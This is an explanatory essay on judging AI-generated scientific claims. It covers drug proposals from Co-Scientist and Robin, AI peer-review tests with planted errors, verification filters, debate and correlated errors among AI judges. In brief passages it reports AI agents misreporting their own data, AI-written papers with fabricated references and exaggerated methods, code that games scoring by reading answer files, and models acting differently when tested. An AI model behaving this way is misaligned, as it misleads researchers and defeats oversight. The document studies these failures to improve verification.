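Other AI systems only propose ideas, and people do the laboratory work. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents built on the company's Gemini model. Some agents generate hypotheses from published papers, others criticise those hypotheses, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks them. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked the system to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

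Cancer specialists read Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked proposals and chose five drugs to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Three of the five reduced the cells' survival. The most potent was binimetinib, which is already used to treat melanoma. In an earlier trial, it had done little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist's proposal was to try it as an initial treatment instead.

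In a harder test, the team asked the AI for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Specialists picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. The team tested it on four leukaemia cell lines and, as a control, on a line of blood cells without the disease. They repeated each experiment three times and measured the concentration needed to halve the cells' viability.

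| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | control | 180 |
| HL-60 | leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | leukaemia | 1,750 |

KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this gap because a useful drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that healthy cells survive. But NOMO-1 cells were about as sensitive as the control, and it took about five times the control's dose to affect HL-60 cells and ten times to affect MOLM-13 cells. A patient whose leukaemia resembled HL-60 or MOLM-13 would probably get more harm than benefit. The results therefore support a narrower hypothesis, that KIRA6 may work against leukaemias like KG-1a.

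The control cells show whether a drug is selective, but not whether Co-Scientist is good at choosing drugs. To measure that, the team would have needed to test drugs chosen at random, or by specialists who had not seen the AI's list. Many cancer drugs kill many kinds of dividing cells, so it is unclear whether three hits out of five is unusual.

### Five drugs for liver scarring

A second project did compare Co-Scientist's choices with an expert's, though it tested only five drugs. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, a co-author of the Co-Scientist paper, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Peltz chose two drugs from his own knowledge of the field, and Co-Scientist chose three. His laboratory tested them on organoids, small clumps of human liver cells that behave somewhat like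 a liver. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of those two, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer drug.

We can calculate how surprising this is as we did for Fisher's cups of tea. Two of the five drugs worked, and there are ten ways to pick two from five. In three of those ten, both drugs come from Co-Scientist's list. If the AI had no advantage over Peltz, it would still get a result this good 30% of the time. The experiment provides reasonable evidence about vorinostat but little evidence about whether Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert.

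Gottweis and colleagues also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary AI models. For each of 11 research questions, biomedical experts ranked the four systems' answers from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is close to the 2.5 that each system would average if all four were equally good. The team acknowledges that the comparison was too small for reliable conclusions.

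### Robin and the ageing retina

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest further experiments. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* notes that people carried out the laboratory work and that FutureHouse collaborated with the universities of Oxford and Fordham.

The team asked Robin for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. A layer of cells behind the retina engulfs and digests worn-out material from the light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer engulf more. According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), KL001 and the existing glaucoma drug ripasudil both did so in laboratory tests. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks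 and colleagues, 2026) adds that the published work includes tests on primary human cells, which are taken directly from human tissue and usually behave more naturally than cell lines grown in laboratories for decades.

Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions as Robin from the same raw data. This is a useful check on Robin's analysis, but a contaminated sample or a badly chosen test would have misled the analysts too.

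Increased engulfing of debris in a dish also doesn't show that the drugs would save a patient's sight. The team announced "a novel treatment" in its 2025 preprint, but described "promising therapeutic candidates" in the *Nature* abstract. Nature Asia says the team recognises that the drugs would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### Was the answer already in the literature?

An AI system that has processed millions of papers may repeat a known answer that its users have not seen. The most discussed case involves José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade studying pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes between bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need a tail to get into a new cell. The team found that the pieces take tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets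 them enter several species.

Before the team published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched the team's. Penadés asked Google whether it had seen his files, and the company said it had not.

The complete answer had not been published, so this was a blind test like those CASP runs for protein structures. But much of the answer was public. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper whose title said that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread in nature. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received that paper as part of its instructions. The remaining step was to see that tails from different phages would let the DNA enter different bacterial species. That inference is useful, and the group had taken years to establish it, but it is a much smaller step than working out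 the whole mechanism from nothing. The test also had only one question, so we can't infer from it how often Co-Scientist would be right.

*New Scientist* also quoted biologist Steven O'Reilly as saying that the drugs Co-Scientist suggested for liver scarring were already well known to reduce it. If so, Peltz's experiment confirmed that Co-Scientist can find relevant work in a large literature, which is useful to researchers but is not a discovery.

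Robin's proposal of ripasudil is a less clear case. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that, as far as the FutureHouse team knows, nobody had proposed this class of drug for dry macular degeneration. However, other laboratories have studied ripasudil in the same kind of retinal cell. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* describes tests related to scarring in macular degeneration. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* reports that ripasudil performed best in a screen of drugs for preventing a change that leads to scarring, and describes research on it for the wet form. The proposal may well have been new, but it linked a drug and a cell type that specialists were already studying together.

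An old idea can help a patient as much as a new one, but anyone who wants to predict how the system will do on a question that nobody has answered needs to know whether its ideas were new. Gaps in the literature also affect these systems. Co-Scientist reads only open-access papers, and Gottweis and colleagues point out that failed experiments often go unpublished, so it may recommend something that another laboratory has already tried without success.

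### Right results with wrong explanations

An AI system may also get a good result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". The study looked for it in 28 runs of AI coding agents, 20 of them with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find a way to tell apart two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, using the arrival times of light at a detector buried in ice. They worked with a simulation, so they could generate as much data as they needed.

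One good measure is the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first flash. At 10 metres from the particle's path, this was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. Three of the five agents that received no hints instead measured the share arriving in roughly the first quarter of each event's own duration, which was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. They explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst, although in their own data muons did.

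The mistake came from measuring time as a fraction of each event's total length, which a single late photon can extend. Electron events contain far more light, so they are more likely to include a few very late photons. If most of the light from an electron arrives within 10 nanoseconds but one photon arrives at 100, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes nearly all the light. A muon event, with fewer late photons, might last only 20 nanoseconds, so its first quarter would last 5. The agents had mostly measured how long the events were, and at 25 metres the difference between the particles disappeared.

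| Instructions | Runs | Right-looking result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, no hints | 5 | 3 |
| Five-step research procedure | 5 | 0 |
| Good measure supplied | 5 | 0 |
| Background containing a false claim | 5 | 1 |
| Two other AI models | 8 | 3 |

All five agents that received the false claim tested and rejected it. One of them then missed an error of its own. To defend the measure it preferred, it claimed that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7.

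Eulig proposes testing each claim just outside the conditions in which the agent established it, for example at 25 metres if the agent used only 10 and 20. This test catches claims that are too general, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Eulig found the other errors only by recalculating the results with the good measure, which is impossible when nobody knows what that measure is. The study covers one problem and a small number of runs, so the overall rate of 7 in 28 is a poor guide to how often agents make such mistakes elsewhere. The study does show that a reader who checks only the headline result will miss these mistakes.

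### Few null hypotheses and few low marks

In June 2026 a much larger study by Bao, Wu and colleagues, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, examined the ideas that AI models propose. The team started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 AI models the puzzle behind each paper, without the paper's own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They then invited the scientists who wrote the papers to rate the models' hypotheses. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

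To guard against known answers, Bao and colleagues left out arXiv papers, which AI models are commonly trained on, and used software to discard any puzzle that paraphrased the authors' hypothesis. They also repeated part of the study with 2026 articles that had never appeared as preprints.

Researchers found that AI models hardly ever propose that an expected effect is absent. Human authors do so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. One likely cause is that journals prefer positive results, so the models have seen few negative ones.

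AI models also rarely rejected ideas. When Bao and colleagues asked them to rate hypotheses, nearly all their marks fell in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement). The models also gave higher ratings to ideas from AI. On a nine-point scale for novelty, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' own 4.36.

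The scientists could also be wrong. They preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, and nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory. But the results are a good reason to distrust a system that uses AI judges to rank its own ideas, as Co-Scientist's tournament does. The bias can be reduced by training a model on scientists' ratings. Bao and colleagues trained a small one this way, and it predicted the scientists' preferences up to 27% better than leading AI judges.

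### Tying each claim to its evidence

Earlier audits had found that serious faults may not be visible in a finished AI paper. Luo and colleagues, for example, detected selective reporting by examining code and logs. Eulig cites another audit, by Beel and colleagues, which found that 42% of the experiments run by an early version of Sakana's AI Scientist failed.

Google researchers have tried to prevent such faults by making an AI system keep its evidence as it works. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a prototype that links every claim in a paper to a particular source. References must come from a search of a database of real papers, and reported scores from a record that the system can't edit. Before the paper is finished, a separate program compares each claim with its source and tones down any that overstate it.

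They also built an audit with four checks:

1. Does the reported score reappear when someone runs the code again?
2. Does the code solve the task, or does it exploit the scoring or read the answer file?
3. Does every cited paper exist?
4. Does the code do what the paper's method section describes?

Meng and Pfister applied the audit to 75 papers that Science One and competing systems had written about five computing problems. In the worst system's papers, 21% of the references were to papers that don't exist. Science One's papers had no such references, and all their scores were reproduced. Some papers from other systems described sophisticated methods such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" when the code contained a simple rule of thumb.

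Google designed both the audit and the system that did best on it, so an outside audit would be more convincing. The fourth check also relies on AI judges, although comparing a description with code is a better-defined task than rating an idea's novelty. Others can easily repeat the first three checks.

It is less clear how much this would help in a laboratory. Every compound that the A-Lab reported was linked to a real X-ray pattern, and rerunning the software on that pattern would have given the same answer. Meng and Pfister do require that evidence "genuinely support" a claim. The A-Lab's evidence did not, but an auditor could have seen this only by knowing which other compounds to consider.

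### How far confirmation has gone

| Finding | Evidence so far | Who did the tests |
|---|---|---|
| KIRA6 acts on some leukaemia cells | cell lines | Co-Scientist's developers and collaborators |
| Vorinostat reduces liver scarring | organoids | Peltz's laboratory |
| Ripasudil helps retinal cells engulf debris | cells, including primary human cells | Robin's developers and collaborators |
| DNA carrying resistance genes uses tails from many phages | experiments on bacteria | Penadés's laboratory |
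| A cheaper recipe for making proteins | more than 36,000 reactions | Ginkgo Bioworks with OpenAI |

The finding about phage tails has the best support because Penadés's team had done its experiments before the AI made its suggestion, so the AI could not have influenced them. For the same reason, the AI added little to what the team already knew.

The protein recipe is the easiest to check. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that an OpenAI agent used Ginkgo's robots to run experiments and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Another laboratory could mix the same ingredients and measure the yield without needing to know why the recipe works.

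In each of these cases, the AI's developers or people working with them did the tests. Tests in cells and organoids support the two drug proposals from Co-Scientist and the one from Robin. The evidence for each would be considerably stronger if an unconnected laboratory got the same results, and only a clinical trial can show whether the drugs help patients.

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. AI software identified the protein the drug acts on and helped to design the molecule. In a randomised trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so a larger one is needed to find out whether the benefit is real.

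### The laboratory bottleneck

Google DeepMind's researchers argue that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them is as slow and expensive as before. Cells take time to grow however quickly a computer proposes the next experiment. One error deep in a long AI report can also waste months of laboratory work, and it may take an expert to notice it. The researchers recommend that governments pay for more laboratories, including automated ones, and open existing facilities to people who want to test AI predictions. Google sells AI and would benefit from this spending, but laboratory capacity is in fact short. *From prediction to realization* notes that AI has identified millions of stable inorganic structures and that laboratories had made only several hundred of them. A single laboratory working at the A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days would need about 1,800 years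 to attempt the 2.2 million crystals DeepMind has predicted.

Automation has made testing faster in some fields. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million small experiments a week, and the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. But more tests of poor ideas would mostly produce more false positives, as they did in genetics. Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences argues that major discoveries depend more on intelligence than on the number of experiments. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, would rather build better models of disease than run far more experiments at the same 90% failure rate.

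The A-Lab's history suggests that interpreting experimental results can take longer than running the experiments. Its robots tested 353 recipes in 17 days, but more than two years passed before *Nature* published a corrected account of what they had made.

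## When neither a proof nor an experiment can settle an AI finding

Both sides in the A-Lab dispute agreed that X-ray patterns were the right evidence but read them differently. For some claims no such evidence exists, or it will arrive too late. Physicists who accept every prediction of quantum mechanics still disagree about what the theory means, because its main interpretations predict the same measurements. Nobody can check a forecast of the sea level in 2150 until then, but people have to decide where to build long before that. An argument that an AI system is safe to release is also hard to check. Engineers can test the system in thousands of situations, but the argument is about situations they have not tried, and the system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

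The 2026 *AI for Science* workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, took up how to judge AI claims when the truth is "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". People can still test the reviewers who assess such a claim, test the system that produced it, or restate the argument so that it is easier to judge. None of these can show that the claim is true, but each gives some idea of how much to rely on it.

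### Planting errors to test reviewers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many they found. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reports that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found about three per paper, and training helped only slightly.

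Researchers now test AI reviewers in the same way. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting information. The best system then found 71 errors and the worst found 30. The best system cost about 30 cents a paper. Together, the systems found 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the authors had preregistered the study and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a careful reader would ask how many other analyses the authors had tried.

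Litvak did not check whether the systems' other comments were correct. The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and a reviewer that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score on this test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by also giving each system clean copies of the papers. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. Three leading models given the same one-sentence instruction found 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors in astrophysics papers, so we learn very little from hearing that an AI reviewed a paper unless we know which AI. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

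How many errors an AI reviewer finds also depends on the type of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best AI reviewer found only 27% of the errors, though it used a much smaller model than the best reviewers in the other studies.

| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
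| Godlee and colleagues | people | 8 in one medical paper | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | people | 9 major ones in each of three medical papers | 29% to 33% on average |
| Litvak | AI | 100 in ten psychology papers | 71% by the best |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | AI | 357 in 30 preprints | 71% (astrophysics) and 81% (machine learning) by the best |
| *ProReviewer* | AI | 1 in each of 115 papers | 27% by the best |

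The studies used different papers and different errors, so the table does not show that AI reviewers are better than people. Planted errors, like LIGO's fake signals, test only for problems that someone thought to plant. A mistaken interpretation of quantum mechanics might contain no false statement that a reviewer could point to. A reviewer who misses most planted errors is a poor judge of such an argument, but finding them all is not enough to show that a reviewer can judge it well.

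### Judging one proposed error at a time

AI systems can also produce far more arguments than experts have time to read. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) filter solutions before experts review them. If the filter rejects a rare correct solution, a discovery may be lost, while a wrong solution that gets through only wastes an expert's time. They therefore limit the share of correct solutions that the filter may reject, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible.

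Their system, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from judging them. An AI model examines the whole solution, then its halves, then its quarters, and lists anything that might be wrong. A second AI step considers one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each error. If it judges any one error to be that serious in enough of the 16 attempts, the system rejects the solution. Experts read only the solutions that remain.

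The idea is that judging a specific objection is easier than judging whether a long argument is sound. The team compared this method with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They used mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the system, and chose relatively weak models so that the problems would be hard. The table shows, for one of these models, the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

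| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, 46% fewer wrong solutions reached the experts than with voting, and 57% fewer after the extra training. To see what this means for an expert, let p be the share of solutions that are correct, R the share of wrong ones that the filter rejects and F the share of correct ones that it loses. The number of solutions an expert has to read for each correct one is

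1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F)).

If one research-level solution in 100 is correct and F is 5%, this comes to about 68 with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 after the extra training. The reduction is useful, but most of what the expert reads is still wrong.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because the team chose the rejection thresholds using the same problems it measured the results on. But the method has also worked outside the benchmarks. With stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics papers the team examined, and experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected, so a real error in a paper does not necessarily refute its main claim.

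Setting the threshold requires a collection of arguments already known to be correct. Forecasters could use old forecasts that have come true, but physicists have no collection of interpretations they agree are right. Physicists could still use the list of proposed errors, but they would not know how often the filter would reject a good idea.

### Asking a model from the past for a later discovery

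Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. We could build a record for an AI system on big theoretical ideas by asking it for discoveries that people have already made, but modern training text contains the answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test of this problem. A language model was given pairs of rival theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asked to pick the one that reinterpreted the facts. It was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names and 48% when the researchers disguised them, where guessing would give 50%. It still recognised relativity every time, because the formula identified the theory. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the model also did much worse on two invented examples without meaningful names.

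As a stricter test, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. As in the CASP contests, the model's training data could not include the answer.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work, so researchers have to train a new model on old text. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from English text published before 1930. Its makers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages because these tools can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks, made up of questions about 2,344 events between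 1700 and 2025. If a model supposedly from 1913 can answer questions about later events, its training data probably includes later text.

Michael Hla has tried a version of the rediscovery test. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. Hla gave it the results of experiments that led to quantum mechanics and relativity. He reported glimpses of the right ideas, such as a statement that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but the model did not derive either theory.

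This failure is weak evidence about what AI can do, because Hla's model was tiny by current standards. The supply of old text is also limited, so a model trained only on text up to 1911 would know much less than a modern one, however well it could reason. A success would be more informative if the researchers reported every attempt. A model that produced general relativity along with 10,000 wrong theories would have shown little judgement. The question can also reveal part of the answer. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, and whoever writes the question today knows that these were the ideas to pursue.

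A model that passed a rediscovery test might still be unreliable on questions that nobody can check. These tests have to use ideas that later scientists confirmed. General relativity, for example, explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers tested its prediction about starlight during an eclipse in 1919. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where they can correct mistakes. On other questions, they can reward a model only for answers that somebody likes, which may make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

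For forecasts, we can partly measure the gap. If a system has made forecasts for one, two, five and ten years ahead, we can see how quickly its accuracy falls and make a rough guess about its accuracy at 20 years. We have no similar way to use a system's accuracy on checkable physics to estimate how reliable it is about the meaning of quantum mechanics.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who could not have answered the question alone decides which has won. Developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

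Suppose one system states the total of 1,024 numbers, its opponent says the total is wrong, and the judge has time to look at only one number. The first system has to give separate totals for the two halves of the list. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the opponent chooses that half. They then divide it in the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge settles the dispute by looking it up.

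In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% when two debating programs chose them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped less consistently when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, which is the more relevant case for an argument whose evidence is already public.

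Results from 2025 were also mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about Covid-19 and the climate about 10% more accurately with a debate than with advice from a single AI. Debate is meant for systems that know more than people do, but Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that it would work only about 52% of the time when the debaters were 400 Elo points ahead of the judge, and less often at larger gaps. A chess player with a 400-point lead would expect to score about 91%.

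In 2026 Nie and colleagues tested a related method, in which several AI models discuss a solution without a weaker judge. On Hard2Verify, combining these discussions with voting rejected 79% of wrong solutions and at most 5% of correct ones. When a separate step judged each proposed error instead, the share of wrong solutions rejected rose to 85%. Debate may therefore work best when it produces a specific objection that someone can assess.

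Debate can also fail when the honest side knows that a conclusion is wrong but cannot find the mistake. In the numbers example, the opponent might know that the total is impossible but not which half is wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if small errors in these estimates do not change the conclusion, and many long arguments may not meet this condition.

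The example also works only because the judge can look up the last number. A debate about quantum mechanics may end with one side claiming that its interpretation is simpler, and a debate about the sea level in 2150 may end with an assumption about what future governments will do. The judge can't look up either one. Debate can still expose bad arguments in such cases, but if both sides argue well, the judge has to rely on opinion.

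### Leaving people only the assumptions

A proof assistant can at least separate the assumptions from the reasoning. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), AI agents wrote scientific arguments in Lean. Lean checked that the conclusions followed from the assumptions, and a person read only the assumptions and conclusions.

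One task was to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from a box. An ordinary written answer can easily leave out that drawn balls are not put back, but in Lean the agent had to state this. Two agents each solved four such tasks. The full proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and a person had to read 16 to 97 of those lines.

The tasks were simple, and Medvedev and colleagues point out that scientists usually infer a theory from observations, which Lean cannot do without further assumptions. An argument that an AI system is safe would probably depend on the assumption that the system will behave after release as it did in tests. Stating that assumption in Lean would not make it true, but would make it hard for a reader to overlook.

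### AI reviewers that share a mistake

An AI reviewer, judge or debater may make the same mistake as the system that produced the claim. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six AI models on questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though nobody told it whose answer it was.

A different model helps less than one might hope. Suppose that two reviewers each accept a false claim with probability p, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). The chance that both accept it is

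p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If p is 10% and the errors are unrelated, this is 1%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which would raise it to 4.5%. Kohli's models had to judge how two sentences were related, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli calculated that the nine models were worth

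9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models by reading their internal activity instead of their answers. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. How often both accepted a false claim depended more on how often each model was wrong than on whether the two were related. More accurate models may not prevent shared errors either, because Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

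Other studies found less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models checking the work of AI agents, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software and related documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 43% of the errors, and replacing one with a review by a different model raised this to 57%. Song acknowledges that the second model may simply have been a better reviewer.

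Part of the disagreement comes from how people combine the reviews. In a vote, a reviewer who notices a mistake can lose to several who don't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84%, less than the best single model's 91%. When reviewers look for specific errors, one good objection can be enough, which is why Litvak's systems together found 93 errors. Asking several models for objections is therefore better than asking them for votes, although someone then has to sort out the false alarms. No way of combining reviews helps with a mistake that all the models share.

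### Passing a test without doing the task

An AI system may also learn to pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In their audit of AI-written papers, Meng and Pfister checked for one form of this, code that scores well by reading the answer file.

A good result on any of these tests can come from a shortcut. A reviewer can find planted errors by objecting to everything, a model can "rediscover" a theory that leaked into its training data, and a debater can win by being persuasive rather than right. Researchers can rule out some of these shortcuts by including papers with no planted errors, asking about events that happened after the training data ends, and using judges who know the answers to some of the debates. They also need new material for each test. Litvak published the altered papers and their errors, so future models may train on them, but anyone can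 plant new errors in ten other papers.

Auditors can recognise cheating when they know what an honest solution would look like. For a claim that nobody can check, they may have no such solution for comparison. A low rate of cheating on checkable questions is some reason to trust the system, but like any other track record on those questions, it may not carry over to claims that nobody can check.

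### Rules that research communities are trying

Some communities are changing their rules before these problems are solved. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer-science conference, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026 and expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes its changes as experiments. Each author may submit at most five papers. Authors must give their names, and the organisers publish every submission, so that reviewers can use AI tools without breaking confidentiality. Everyone must disclose how they used AI.

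Authors must also submit a video in which at least one of them explains the paper. The organisers worry about people who generate a result with AI and then cannot answer basic questions about it. A video is a reasonable test of whether someone can present the work, but an author can rehearse an explanation written by AI. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but would take much more of the reviewers' time.

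Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose recording how well people understand each finding. They call a finding "verified" if researchers have checked it by a method their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is also "understood" if members of the field can explain, defend and challenge it. Researchers reporting an AI finding would state whether any human can explain why it holds, and those who later rely on an unexplained finding would have to disclose that. Funders would pay for research to explain these findings, starting with those that would do the most damage if they failed.

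This would not prevent people from using something before they understand it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full explanation of how they work, because patients could see that they worked. The labels fit the Riemann proof well, since mathematicians verified it within a day and are still trying to understand it. They fit an interpretation of quantum mechanics less well. Physicists can explain, defend and challenge it, but it cannot count as understood under these definitions because nobody has verified it. Such claims need their own label, or readers may assume that someone has checked a claim because it is clearly explained.

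In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) suggest that before relying on an AI contribution, a researcher should write down the claim, the checks and any open questions, then accept, revise, reject or defer the claim. They say that agreement among AI models does not count as independent verification. Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure improves researchers' decisions, but the option to defer is useful for claims that cannot be settled now. A researcher who defers a claim has to record what evidence is missing and when to look again. A forecast for 2150, for example, could stay on file as an open question, with dates for checking its predictions for earlier years.
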